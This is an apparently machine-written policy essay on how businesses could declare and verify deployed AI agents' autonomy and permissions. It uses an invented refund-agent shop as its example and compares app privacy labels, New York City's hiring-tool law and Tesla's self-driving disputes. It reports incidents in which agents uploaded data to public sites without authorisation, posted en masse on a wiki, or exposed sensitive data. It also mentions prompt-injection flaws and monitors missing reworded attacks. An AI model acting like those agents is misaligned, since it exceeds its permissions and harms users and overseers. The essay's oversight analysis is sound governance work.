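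Given perfect labels for the personal data in each message, C-Trace let no violations through and blocked no harmless requests. That mostly confirms that the rules work as written, since the software received correct information. The more realistic test added errors to the labels. When 10% of the labels were missing, C-Trace let through up to 12% of violations, depending on the agent and the rule, and when half were missing, it let through up to 60%. When the researchers instead added wrong labels at a rate of 10%, it blocked up to 16% of harmless requests.

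The rule against unlisted purposes still worked when half the labels for personal data were missing, because it relies on the purpose in the policy file instead. In *SentinelAgent*, Patil (2026) found a similar contrast in a system for agents that delegate work to one another. The system blocked all 30 attacks by an attacker who did not know which calls and outputs it permitted. But its check on whether a task still matched the user's original intent missed 20 of 23 carefully reworded attacks. Software can therefore reliably apply entries about amounts, recipients and tools. Entries that depend on what a customer meant, such as "only if the customer asks", still need people to read a sample.

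C-Trace also did better than filters that look at each message separately. Microsoft's Presidio, which detects personal data, let through nearly all the consent violations because it kept no record of whether the customer had consented. The shop needs a similar record across messages to enforce its limit per order.

The log of blocked calls is also worth reading. If the payment software stopped two over-limit attempts in September and 60 in October, the declared limit held in both months, but the agent or its customers changed in some way the shop should investigate.

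### Who can see what

No single party can check a whole declaration:

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Each request to its model, including the instructions and conversation sent with it | Reviews by the customer's staff, and which requests belong to the same task |
| Platform or tool company | Actions on its own service and any approvals it enforces | The agent's activity on other services |
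| Deployer | Its own settings, logs and staff | Agents that employees set up without telling anyone, and changes inside the supplier's model |
| Outsider | Its own dealings with the agent, and anything the agent does in public | Everyone else's cases |

A provider can see many agents but has limited detail about each one. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session. If a refund agent split one large refund into three small ones and each request arrived separately, Anthropic could not tell. Providers can also be slow to notice or report problems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

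The deployer can see the most about an agent in use, but only if it knows the agent exists. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that controls limited to registered agents cover only the compliant ones. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. The operator of a platform that size can record each session's permissions automatically, which is more reliable than asking every employee to fill in a form.

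Outsiders mostly depend on luck to learn what a deployed agent actually does. In September 2026, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers reconstructed the episode from the wiki's public edit history, and that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Most agents leave no such public record, and Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind.

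One customer can sometimes prove a declaration false. If it says that staff review large claims, and a 150-euro refund arrives four seconds after the claim, nobody can have looked at the photographs. But that customer cannot confirm that staff review everyone else's large claims, so an absence of complaints is poor evidence that the declaration is true.

### When agents went beyond their limits

Bühler and colleagues describe two of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, several agents were building a spreadsheet together and had to use only local files. A fault in their environment stopped them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service.

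A declaration that repeated the rule, "the agents use local files only", would have been false and might have reassured people. A tool entry that also stated how the limit was enforced would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the agents could reach public websites and that nothing in the software prevented an upload. Even then, it would have helped only if someone read the entry, recognised the gap and had the power to block the connection.

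In the other incident, an agent had already found the correct data on its own machine. Without authorisation, it uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. The entry "the agent can browse the web" would not have warned many readers of this risk, since browsing sounds like reading. "The agent can send data to any website" describes the same tool and makes the danger clear.

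A declaration would probably have helped more with detecting these uploads than with preventing them. Software could have compared a network log kept outside the agent with a list of permitted websites and flagged either upload within seconds. Without the list, the upload's address would not have stood out from the others in the log.

Both incidents began with ordinary obstacles rather than an attacker. The shop should therefore test its agent not only with fraudulent claims but also when something breaks, for instance by taking the order system offline for an hour.

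A description of an agent's purpose can be equally misleading. In *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, Landymore reports a security incident in March 2026 that exposed sensitive data to people who were not authorised to see it. The incident began when an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from a colleague on an internal forum. That task does not appear to put data at risk, so a declaration that gave only the agent's purpose would have made the agent look harmless.

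### When to write a new declaration

Hsu and colleagues attach two expiry conditions to each profile. The first is a date, which is one month away in both worked examples. The second is a list of changes that can void the profile early. The list includes a new area of work, more serious kinds of action, wider access, the removal of an important control, new routes for delegating work to other agents, and any change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour. If a company runs many agents on one platform, a material change to the platform voids all their profiles.

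Voiding the whole record is reasonable for a bank's internal assurance, but it would be too blunt for the shop's public declaration. A shop that revised its agent's instructions every fortnight would rarely have a valid record, and customers would lose the refund limit, which the payment software enforces whatever the instructions contain. A one-month expiry would also come before the end of the 37-day trial needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Dating and renewing each entry separately avoids both problems:

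| Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or wider access for an existing account | Keep the tool switched off until the shop has tested it and updated the tool and authority entries |
| A higher refund limit | Update the authority and approval entries, and test amounts just above and below the new limit |
| A new model or rewritten instructions | Keep the entries that software enforces, and mark the others "not yet retested" |
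| Removal of an approval rule or another control | Correct the declaration before the change takes effect |
| Less staff time for approvals, or a lower catch rate for planted errors | Rewrite the approval entry to match |
| A new person in charge of the agent | Have that person review and sign the record |
| A new design for the claims page, with the same questions | Nothing |

Software can detect most of these changes by comparing the live settings with the declaration every night. Hsu and colleagues describe how this might work for a bank's payments agent. When the supplier releases a new model, the change matches an item on the list, and the profile is suspended the same day until the bank has retested the agent. They also mention a stricter alternative, in which a profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. The shop needs that rule at least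 for its approval entry, because staff can stop reading the claims without any setting changing.

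## Deciding what to make public

The shop's record now covers the refund limits, the time staff spend on approvals, the names of accounts, and which rules exist only in the agent's instructions. The shop has to decide who may read each part. It can safely publish most of what a customer needs, because customers already see it or could find it out by making a few refund claims. The risky details mostly concern how the shop enforces its limits and detects fraud, and customers have little use for those.

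### What developers publish now

The best evidence of current practice is the index of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues, who filled in its 45 fields using only documents, websites and demos that were public by the end of 2025. They did not test how the agents behave, so the index can show that a company describes a stop button but not that the button works. A field may also be empty because the company has a safeguard but never documented it.

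The researchers rated autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, which runs from L1, where the user does most of the directing, to L5, where the user only observes. Eight of the 45 fields cover safety, including guardrails, outside testing and known incidents.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
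| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business | 13 | L1 to L2 while someone designs the agent, L3 to L5 once deployed | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | – | 135 of 240 (56%) |

The autonomy ranges are typical values, not maximums. Staufer and colleagues count ChatGPT Agent among the chat agents but rate it L2 to L4. Business agents become more autonomous once deployed because an event such as a new email can trigger them without anyone's involvement. Safety information is therefore scarcer for the agents that people supervise less.

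The companies document a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. The researchers found no documented stop control for four others that can run on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents at once but not individually.

For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally leave this to the deployer. That number may have fallen since August 2026, when the EU's disclosure duty began to apply.

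Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. The index's first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), got replies from 36% of developers, though Staufer and colleagues attribute the difference to the academic groups it included. *The AI Agent Index* recorded 33 fields for each of 67 systems. It found documentation for 70.1% of the systems, but a safety policy for only 19.4% and outside safety testing for 9%, so developers evidently publish information that helps people use their agents more often than information about safety.

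The refund agent would not appear in either edition. Casper and colleagues note that many customer-service agents exist but did not meet their criteria, and Staufer and colleagues exclude agents built for a single field of work. Researchers have good reasons to concentrate on general-purpose products, but doing so leaves out many of the agents that customers deal with. Only the deployer can supply the missing information, since nobody else knows the agents' settings.

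Voluntary openness can also decline. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades the companies that build the underlying models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Those companies are not deployers, but there is no obvious reason to expect a shop that deploys an agent to be more open.

### Who would use each entry

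The authority entry has the most potential readers, since customers and business partners both need to know what the agent may decide. The main danger of publishing it is that dishonest customers could keep their claims just below the limit.

Customers would use the tool entry mainly to check their privacy, and a line such as "It can open only the order you are asking about" would address that reasonable worry. Attackers would be more interested in the names of the accounts and products behind each tool, because they could use them to pose as the payment company in an email to staff or to look up known flaws in the software. The shop can publish what each tool can do and leave out these names.

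The approval entry helps a customer who is waiting for money or disputing a decision. It could also help a fraudster if the shop had a bad rule for late decisions. For example, if the agent paid any large claim that staff had not opened within two days, a fraudster could submit false claims just before a holiday. But fraudsters could also discover such a rule by waiting, so the shop should change it whether or not it publishes the entry. The shop's actual rule passes late claims to the head of customer service, which gives a fraudster nothing to exploit.

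The reversibility entry most needs to be public. Staff can restore a cancelled order only within 24 hours, and a customer who does not know this may complain on the third day, when it is too late. Publishing the time limits does almost no harm. A fraudster might learn that the shop has trouble recovering a mistaken refund, but most will have assumed that already.

Readers inside a company also need different amounts of detail. Elsayed and Jones found that agent cards help executives see who owns an agent and how risky it is, while builders and security staff need the detailed permissions. A customer's needs are closer to an executive's, and a customer would probably give up reading the shop's full tool table.

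### Would publication help attackers?

Security specialists have already had a similar argument about the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program. Hoole and Angelo, in *Response to Software Bill of Materials Elements*, wrote on behalf of the software company Micro Focus that such lists could make it easier for attackers to scout their targets. Jamil Jaffer of George Mason University's law school made the same point in testimony, according to ITPro's *Software inventories may give hackers 'clearer route for attacks'*. Chris Hughes, a security adviser, accepted that this was partly true but pointed out that attackers already succeed. In September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) and partners in several other countries still issued joint guidance on the value of openness about software components.

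Attackers can use a component list to match a product and version to a known flaw. The refund agent's public entries would include neither the product nor the version. Anyone who has received a refund from the agent already knows that it can pay refunds, so an attacker would learn nothing new from that entry.

Withholding information about a vulnerable agent does not make it safe. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluations specific to Perplexity's browser agent, Comet. In 2025, outside researchers discovered that Comet could take commands from text on a hostile web page, and that specially made links could extract data from services connected to it. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer warns that without proper disclosure, such flaws may be discovered only when someone exploits them. A declaration of Comet's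 permissions would have shown users how much an attacker could reach through these flaws, though it would not have revealed the flaws themselves.

British public bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) calls obscurity a weak defence. According to this guidance, if the general information in a record would put a tool at risk, the tool very likely has weaknesses that need fixing anyway.

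This argument is persuasive for general information but less so for the column in the shop's tool table that shows what enforces each limit. That column shows that only the agent's instructions stop it from cancelling an order nobody asked it to cancel, or from promising compensation in an email. A fraudster who read it would know where persuasion might work. The shop should fix both weaknesses, but this could take weeks, and until then it has a good reason to show the column only to people who can help fix them.

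### Would customers game the refund limit?

If the agent is easier to fool than the staff, a dishonest customer who knows the limit will keep every claim to 100 euros or less. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that three conditions determine whether disclosure allows this kind of gaming: how closely the facts used in a decision match what the decision-maker wants to know, how easily people can change those facts, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. They conclude that people can game decisions in only a narrow range of situations, and that blanket claims about gaming are exaggerated.

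The shop has reason to worry, because the amount of a claim is a poor guide to whether the customer is honest, and customers can change it by splitting a 150-euro purchase into two orders of 75. But a split order leads to a wrong decision only if the agent then pays a false claim that staff would have refused. If that happens often, the main problem is the agent's judgement, and keeping the limit secret would not fix it.

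The limit would also be hard to keep secret. If the agent settles small claims in seconds and staff take hours over large ones, customers can tell who handled theirs. Someone who knew only that the limit was below 200 euros could find it to within about 6 euros in five claims, by halving the range each time. Secrecy would therefore mainly keep the limit from honest customers, who would not bother to test for it as a determined fraudster might.

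The shop could instead have staff check one in 50 small claims at random, which would make the limit less useful to fraudsters. Staff would review about 18 more claims a day, which would take 55 minutes at three minutes each. The shop could announce the checks without weakening them, because nobody would know which claims staff would pick.

By contrast, all three conditions favor secrecy for the signs that the shop treats as evidence of fraud. Suppose it looks closely at anyone who reports three broken items in a year. A fraudster who knew this would stop at two or open a second account, and the shop would pay false claims that it now catches. An honest customer also gains little from knowing the exact number.

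The UK's experience suggests that an organisation can explain how a tool is used without publishing details that would help people game it. Its driving agency uses an algorithm to help decide which garages inspectors should visit, and garages that cheat on vehicle safety tests have a reason to avoid those visits. The UK Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) still lists the tool among those with a public record. The guidance advises public bodies to manage gaming by giving less detail about the design and data, since it may still be safe to explain how a tool fits into a decision.

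Openness may even benefit a firm. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) uses an economic model of firms and the people their algorithms affect to identify a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains from transparency, even though users respond strategically. The result is theoretical, so it does not show that the shop would gain, but it undermines the assumption that firms always lose.

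### Trade secrets and embarrassment

Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the four entries. A competitor can learn the shop's refund limit by buying a few things and returning them. Suppliers may still object, in which case the UK guidance suggests going through the questions with them to show that only general answers are needed. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) warns that broad use of the commercial exemption would undermine the policy, and it expects companies that sell such tools to public bodies to be comfortable with the openness required of those bodies. A ministry can put that expectation in its tender. A small shop has much less bargaining power and may have to choose a supplier that already publishes the information the shop needs.

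Some details are merely embarrassing. The shop's staff spend an average of three minutes on each large claim, and a manager might call this "operationally sensitive" when the real worry is that customers would think it too short. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that warnings about gaming and trade secrets can hide self-serving behaviour by the organisation making the decisions. They propose judging when an organisation should have to disclose more, despite such warnings, by the quality of its decisions, including the kinds of error and how outcomes differ between groups of people.

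One simple measure of this kind is how often staff reverse the agent's refusals when customers ask for a review. If staff reverse one in five, the agent is probably refusing a fair number of genuine claims, and the shop's wish for secrecy deserves more suspicion than if they reverse one in 100. The rate is imperfect because many customers never ask for a review, and those who do may have stronger cases. An auditor could correct for this by having staff re-examine a random sample of refusals, and could also check whether customers writing in a second language are refused more often.

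### Three ways to arrange disclosure

With full publication, the shop would put the entire record on its website. It would have only one version to maintain, and any researcher could compare it with other shops' records. However, fraudsters could read it too, and the shop would write it differently. A manager who knew that everyone would see the column on enforcement might leave out the two limits that exist only in the agent's instructions, and an auditor would lose the most useful information in the record.

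A shop would probably be more candid if its records were private and an auditor or regulator could inspect them on request. It could then describe every weakness. But customers would not learn how to get a decision reviewed or an order restored. They also could not help catch false statements, because they would not know what the shop had stated.

The third arrangement is a public summary plus a fuller record for business partners and regulators. Each partner would see only the parts it needs. The courier, for example, would see whether the agent may cancel a delivery but not how the shop detects fraud. This seems the best choice for most deployments because it gives customers the information they can use without discouraging the shop from writing down its weaknesses.

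Keeping separate public and private versions has two problems. The versions can drift apart, and the shop can move anything inconvenient into the private one. Deriving each entry in the public summary from the fuller record would help with the drift. The UK policy has a good answer to the second problem. An official imagines a full internal record and asks what the department would release if someone requested it under freedom-of-information law. In most cases the official can give a broader description instead of withholding a field. If a whole field must stay private, the policy recommends marking it as exempt and giving a general reason, so readers can see that something is missing and judge whether the reason makes sense.

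The shop could also publish a hash of the fuller record, so that an auditor could confirm after an incident that the shop had not rewritten it.

Tiers don't prevent a company from filling its public summary with trivial facts. Casper and colleagues worried that developers would respond to their index with perfunctory or selective disclosure, which is partly why they did not turn it into a scorecard. A shop could seem open by publishing many true sentences about its commitment to customers while saying nothing about refusals. A fixed set of questions, including "Can the agent refuse my claim?", would make such gaps easier to notice.

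According to the UK guidance, most teams take about three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. Collecting the information takes longer, but the shop has to do that anyway to control its agent.

### The refund agent's public summary

Under the UK standard, organisations publish a basic description that the general public can understand, followed by a more detailed one for readers such as journalists and campaign groups. The shop could do the same on a smaller scale by showing the first paragraph below on its claims page and putting the rest behind a link. The shop and its November figures are invented.

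> An AI system handles refund claims for this shop. It can pay or refuse a claim without asking anyone, as long as the refunds on your order total no more than 100 euros. Our staff decide larger claims, and also smaller ones once the system has reached its daily spending limit. They spend about three minutes on each claim, and the head of customer service takes over if they have not decided within two working days. If the system refuses your claim, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision within 30 days. The system can open only the order you are asking about, send a refund only to the payment method you used, and email only the address on the order. It can cancel an order that we have not dispatched, but it is not allowed to do so unless you ask. It is not allowed to offer discounts or compensation. If it cancels your order by mistake, we will restore it at the original price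 if you tell us within 24 hours. If it pays you too much, we may ask you to return the money. We cannot recall an email, but we will correct a wrong one. In November 2026 the system handled 30,000 claims, and staff decided 2,400 of them. Customers asked us to review 150 refusals, and we reversed 30. We last checked this page on 1 December 2026. The system's authority ends on 31 March 2027 unless we renew it. We have left out some details to prevent fraud, but our auditor can see them. You can write to the refunds team to ask a question or complain.

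In this wording, "can only" describes a limit in software and "not allowed to" describes a rule. Both rules currently depend on the agent's instructions. A very attentive fraudster might work this out, but writing "cannot" instead would be false. The fraudster would gain little by having an order cancelled, and standard emails would remove the other risk.

The summary omits the autonomy level because "L5" would mean nothing to most customers, but the fuller record should include it. The contact is a team rather than a named employee, as the UK guidance recommends, partly because a named person is an easier target for fraudulent emails.

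These details would stay out of the summary:

| Detail | Reason to withhold it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| The signs that the shop treats as evidence of fraud | Fraudsters could avoid them | Auditor and regulator |
| Which limits exist only in the agent's instructions | Fraudsters would know where to try persuasion | Auditor, regulator and the agent's supplier |
| Names of accounts, keys, products and versions | Attackers could impersonate a supplier or look up known flaws | Auditor, and each supplier for its own service |
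| The full text of the agent's instructions | Attackers could study the wording, and competitors could copy it | Auditor |
| The daily limit of 35,000 euros | Customers have no use for the figure | Auditor and payment company |
| Which claims are planted errors | Staff would recognise them | Auditor and whoever plants them |

The daily limit is a borderline case. Reaching it would take at least 350 claims, so publishing the figure would probably do no harm. But a customer only needs to know that small claims sometimes go to staff.

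### Who should sign which part

No one company knows enough to sign the whole record. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, businesses set up their own agents. Staufer and colleagues report that new Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but that agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. HubSpot could truthfully state the default, but only the business knows whether its agent still follows it. The business, in turn, cannot inspect the model that HubSpot has chosen.

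A sensible rule is that whoever can change a fact should sign the statement about it.

| Who signs | What they can vouch for |
|---|---|
| The agent's supplier | Which operations the tools allow, the default settings, how to stop a single agent, and what the platform logs |
| The payment company | That its software holds every refund above the threshold the shop has set |
| The shop | The threshold itself, the accounts the agent uses, who approves claims, how long they have, and what staff can undo |

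The statement "staff decide refunds above 100 euros" therefore needs two signatures. The payment company vouches that the hold works, and the shop vouches that it set the threshold at 100 euros and that staff read the claims. If a 150-euro refund goes out unapproved, the signatures help show whose part failed.

Responsibility for statements about the agent's behaviour is harder to assign, because that behaviour depends on both the supplier's model and the shop's instructions. The shop should sign a statement of what it has observed, such as "in 3,000 test claims, the agent never cancelled an order without a request", and give the date and the model version. It should not promise that the agent will never cancel an order without a request. The supplier should agree to tell the shop before changing the model, since otherwise the shop's statement may describe an agent it no longer uses.

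A supplier with thousands of business customers can write its part of the public summary once and let each of them link to it, which would spare small shops from extracting the information themselves. The shop should still put its own name on the summary, because shoppers bought from the shop, have probably never heard of the supplier, and need one place to complain.

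## Deciding whether to make declarations compulsory

A shop with a well-run agent loses little by publishing a summary like this one, but a shop whose agent refuses genuine claims has good reason not to unless a law requires it. As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction is known to have passed such a law covering the autonomy and permissions of deployed agents. In August, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed four enacted state measures on AI developers and deployers, including New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, but none was about declaring what agents may do. Steptoe's federal list, which covers selected topics, contained one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images.

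Nobody can therefore measure how well compulsory declarations work for agents. But app developers, employers and public bodies already have to publish statements about their software, and researchers and auditors have compared some of those statements with what the software does.

### Privacy labels in app stores

Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to fill in a privacy label that shows what data an app collects and why. Google introduced a similar label for Android apps in 2022. Developers write the labels themselves, and Apple has said it does not verify them, so the scheme resembles a compulsory declaration without independent checks.

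*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran 5,102 iOS apps and compared each app's privacy label with the data the app sent out. It found mismatches in 3,423 apps, or 67%. The researchers had looked for apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies, so the rate among all apps may be lower.

More recently, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) found in *AVP-Inspect* that the problem persists. They built a device that operated 324 apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset for 20 minutes each while software captured their network traffic. At least one disclosure violation occurred in 188 apps, which is 58% of those tested and 76% of the 247 that sent any traffic. Developers had not properly disclosed 61.1% of the privacy-related data flows.

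These figures also count faults in privacy policies and in the machine-readable manifests that Apple asks for, but labels accounted for 1,785 of the 3,452 violations. In 658 cases, the app sent data that, according to its label, it did not collect. The true totals are probably higher, because 20 minutes is too short to reach every part of an app.

Most of these errors seem unintentional. Both studies traced many of them to code that developers had taken from other companies, for example to count users or show advertisements. Xiao and colleagues read 18 guides that such companies had written to help developers complete their labels, and found that 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. Xiong and colleagues reported violations to 119 developers and got ten replies. Four developers had relied on a supplier's documentation, and only two agreed to improve their disclosures. A shop that copies its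 agent's tool list from a supplier could make the same mistake.

Requiring more documents did not help much. Of the 84 Vision Pro apps that included a manifest, 23 declared no tracking but sent data to known tracking sites. The overall rate of 58.0% was almost the same as the 58.6% an earlier study found on Meta's Quest headset, although Apple asks for more detailed disclosures.

Android's labels have similar faults. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices. It also describes a comparison of more than 100,000 apps available in both stores, 60% of which declared different practices in each. Some of those differences may be genuine, since the two versions of an app can contain different code.

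Even an accurate label may not help people much. According to the research reviewed in *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), users struggle with the labels' structure and technical terms, and the labels do little to help them manage their privacy.

A compulsory declaration that nobody checks is likely to contain many honest mistakes. Xiong and colleagues recommend that Apple test apps continuously and penalise developers who repeatedly break the rules. A regulator would find this harder with agents, because researchers can record the traffic from their own headsets but cannot watch a shop's agent handle other people's refunds. However, a shop chooses its own refund limit, so it is less likely to be wrong about that than an app developer is about someone else's code.

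### New York City's law on hiring tools

Apple at least knows which developers must provide a label, because they have to submit their apps to its store, whereas New York City left employers to work out whether its hiring law applied to them.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent bias audit. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example by producing a score that the employer weighs more heavily than any other criterion. The law could therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software.

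For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). But they could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, an uncertainty the paper calls "null compliance". An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might be ignoring the rules.

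Employers also had a financial reason to publish nothing. The maximum fine is $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while evidence of bias could lead to a discrimination case that costs much more. Nearly all the published audits reported results above 0.8, the level below which discrimination is commonly suspected. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

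The city did not make up for these weaknesses with strong enforcement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the agency. A newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble identifying violations by employers that had disclosed nothing. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

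An agent law with a vague trigger would probably fail in the same way. If it applied only to "substantially autonomous" agents, the shop could argue that staff supervise its agent and publish nothing. A better trigger would be whether software can pay, refuse or cancel something for a customer without a person's approval. A regulator could test that by submitting a claim and timing the answer. The law could also require businesses above a certain size that have no such agent to say so. Publishing nothing would then be a violation in itself, although many businesses without agents would have to fill in a form.

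### Registers of government algorithms

A public register solves part of this problem by putting every record in one place. Governments have tried registers with their own departments, which should be the easiest organisations for them to supervise.

The UK government announced in February 2024 that its departments would have to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the standard's register held 33 records in January 2025. This shows that departments were slow to publish records, but the number can't be used to work out how many eligible tools were missing.

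New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies report using. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that a follow-up to a 2023 state audit found the city still had no complete inventory and no formal process for complaints from the public. The city replied that its March 2026 report contained a record number of tools. That doesn't contradict the finding, since a growing list can still omit most of the tools in use.

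The city council has ordered a new office to assess the tools and set up a process for complaints. It was due by June 2026. By September, the city had budgeted six positions but announced nothing further about the office's work.

A register of private agents would be harder to complete because companies often do not know which agents their employees have built, as practitioners in Elsayed and Jones's study complained. Suppliers could help find the missing entries. Stripe, for instance, lets agents connect with tagged keys, so a payment company could tell its customers when they need to register. Until the register was nearly complete, it would need a warning that a business without an entry might still use an agent.

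### Tesla and the choice of a level

California's dispute with Tesla is the closest precedent for an autonomy level with legal consequences. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report every crash and every time the system hands control back to the test driver, and the state publishes these reports. Level 2 driver-assistance features are exempt because the human driver must supervise them at all times.

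Tesla sold its software as "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), an option that cost $10,000 by 2021, but described it more modestly to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla told the DMV in November 2020 that the test version could not recognise or respond to hazards such as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. In December, it added that the software would still be Level 2 after its full release. Meanwhile, Elon Musk was telling investors that the technology would let Teslas earn money as robotaxis.

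According to Electrek, the DMV accepted that the testing rules did not apply to Tesla. Government Technology reports that more than 50 other developers were following those rules, often with two trained test drivers in a vehicle. Tesla was testing its software with selected customers and did not file the reports.

In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021) argued that the DMV was wrong. He distinguished a system's functional level, which describes what it can do now, from its aspirational level, which describes what its developer is trying to build. FSD was functionally Level 2, but Tesla was testing it to produce a car that drives itself. Smith pointed out that every company testing such a car needs a supervising driver, so supervision alone cannot justify an exemption. Later editions of the SAE standard include language that supports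 his view, but California's regulations referred to an older edition without it.

In January 2022, the California DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering how it regulated the company's public self-driving test. *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (Shekhawat and Kalia, 2022) reports that the DMV's reasons included recent software updates, videos of dangerous use and open federal investigations.

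Tesla's Level 2 claim was defensible. The DMV later relied on the same facts in a separate advertising case, where it argued that the cars could not drive themselves and that names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" therefore misled buyers. An administrative judge agreed about "Autopilot", writing that the name "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek (2026).

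The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to change its marketing. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided suspension. The company had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

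Tesla could describe the same product modestly to the regulator and ambitiously to customers because nobody required it to use one description for both. The modest description also spared it from having to disclose its crashes publicly. If a law placed extra duties on L5 agents, the shop would have a similar incentive to understate its agent's autonomy. It could have an employee click "approve all" on a list of small refunds each hour and call the agent L4.

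A law could reduce this temptation by basing duties on facts, such as how much money an agent can pay out in a day without approval. It could also let the regulator change a declared level after reading the approval logs, and require businesses to give customers and officials the same description of an agent.

### What deception law already covers

The Tesla case also shows that governments can act against misleading claims about autonomy without a new law. If the shop falsely wrote that staff review every refund, existing consumer law would probably be enough to challenge the claim.

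But this can take years. The DMV objected to Tesla marketing that began in May 2021, filed its accusations in November 2023 and issued its decision in December 2025. Tesla has since sued to overturn it, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

Customers who sue for themselves can also struggle to bring their claims as a group. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October a US appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers do so. The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. A declaration that every customer had to see before making a claim would make it easier to prove that they had all seen the same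 statement.

Deception law also handles false statements much better than silence. EU consumer law covers misleading omissions, but a court would have to decide whether customers need to know a refund agent's limits. Without a duty to publish, a shop that describes its agent risks being sued over a mistake, while one that publishes nothing is fairly safe.

### Comparing the policy options

Governments have at least five ways to encourage or require declarations. The estimates below show what each would involve for a small shop with one agent, assuming the shop already has the information. The figure of three to five hours comes from UK guidance on writing an algorithm record.

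| Option | Who checks | Cost to a small deployer | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | Customers, journalists and researchers, if anyone | Three to five hours, or nothing if it declines | Careful businesses publish and careless ones don't |
| Condition of public purchasing | The public body buying the agent or service | Nothing, unless it sells to government | Officials file the form and never look at it again |
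| Third-party certificate | An assessor, usually paid by the business it assesses | Probably the highest, with new tests after major changes | Lenient assessors win the most customers, or the certificate describes an old version |
| Public register | Staff check that entries are complete, but not always that they are true | Three to five hours, plus updates | Readers assume that a business with no entry has no agent |
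| Legal duty, with penalties for false statements | A regulator that can inspect settings and logs | Three to five hours, plus updates and perhaps legal advice | Businesses claim to be exempt or write vaguely to avoid fines |

Voluntary publication is the cheapest option, but developers publish very little about safety when the choice is theirs. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents in their index had agent-specific safety evaluations.

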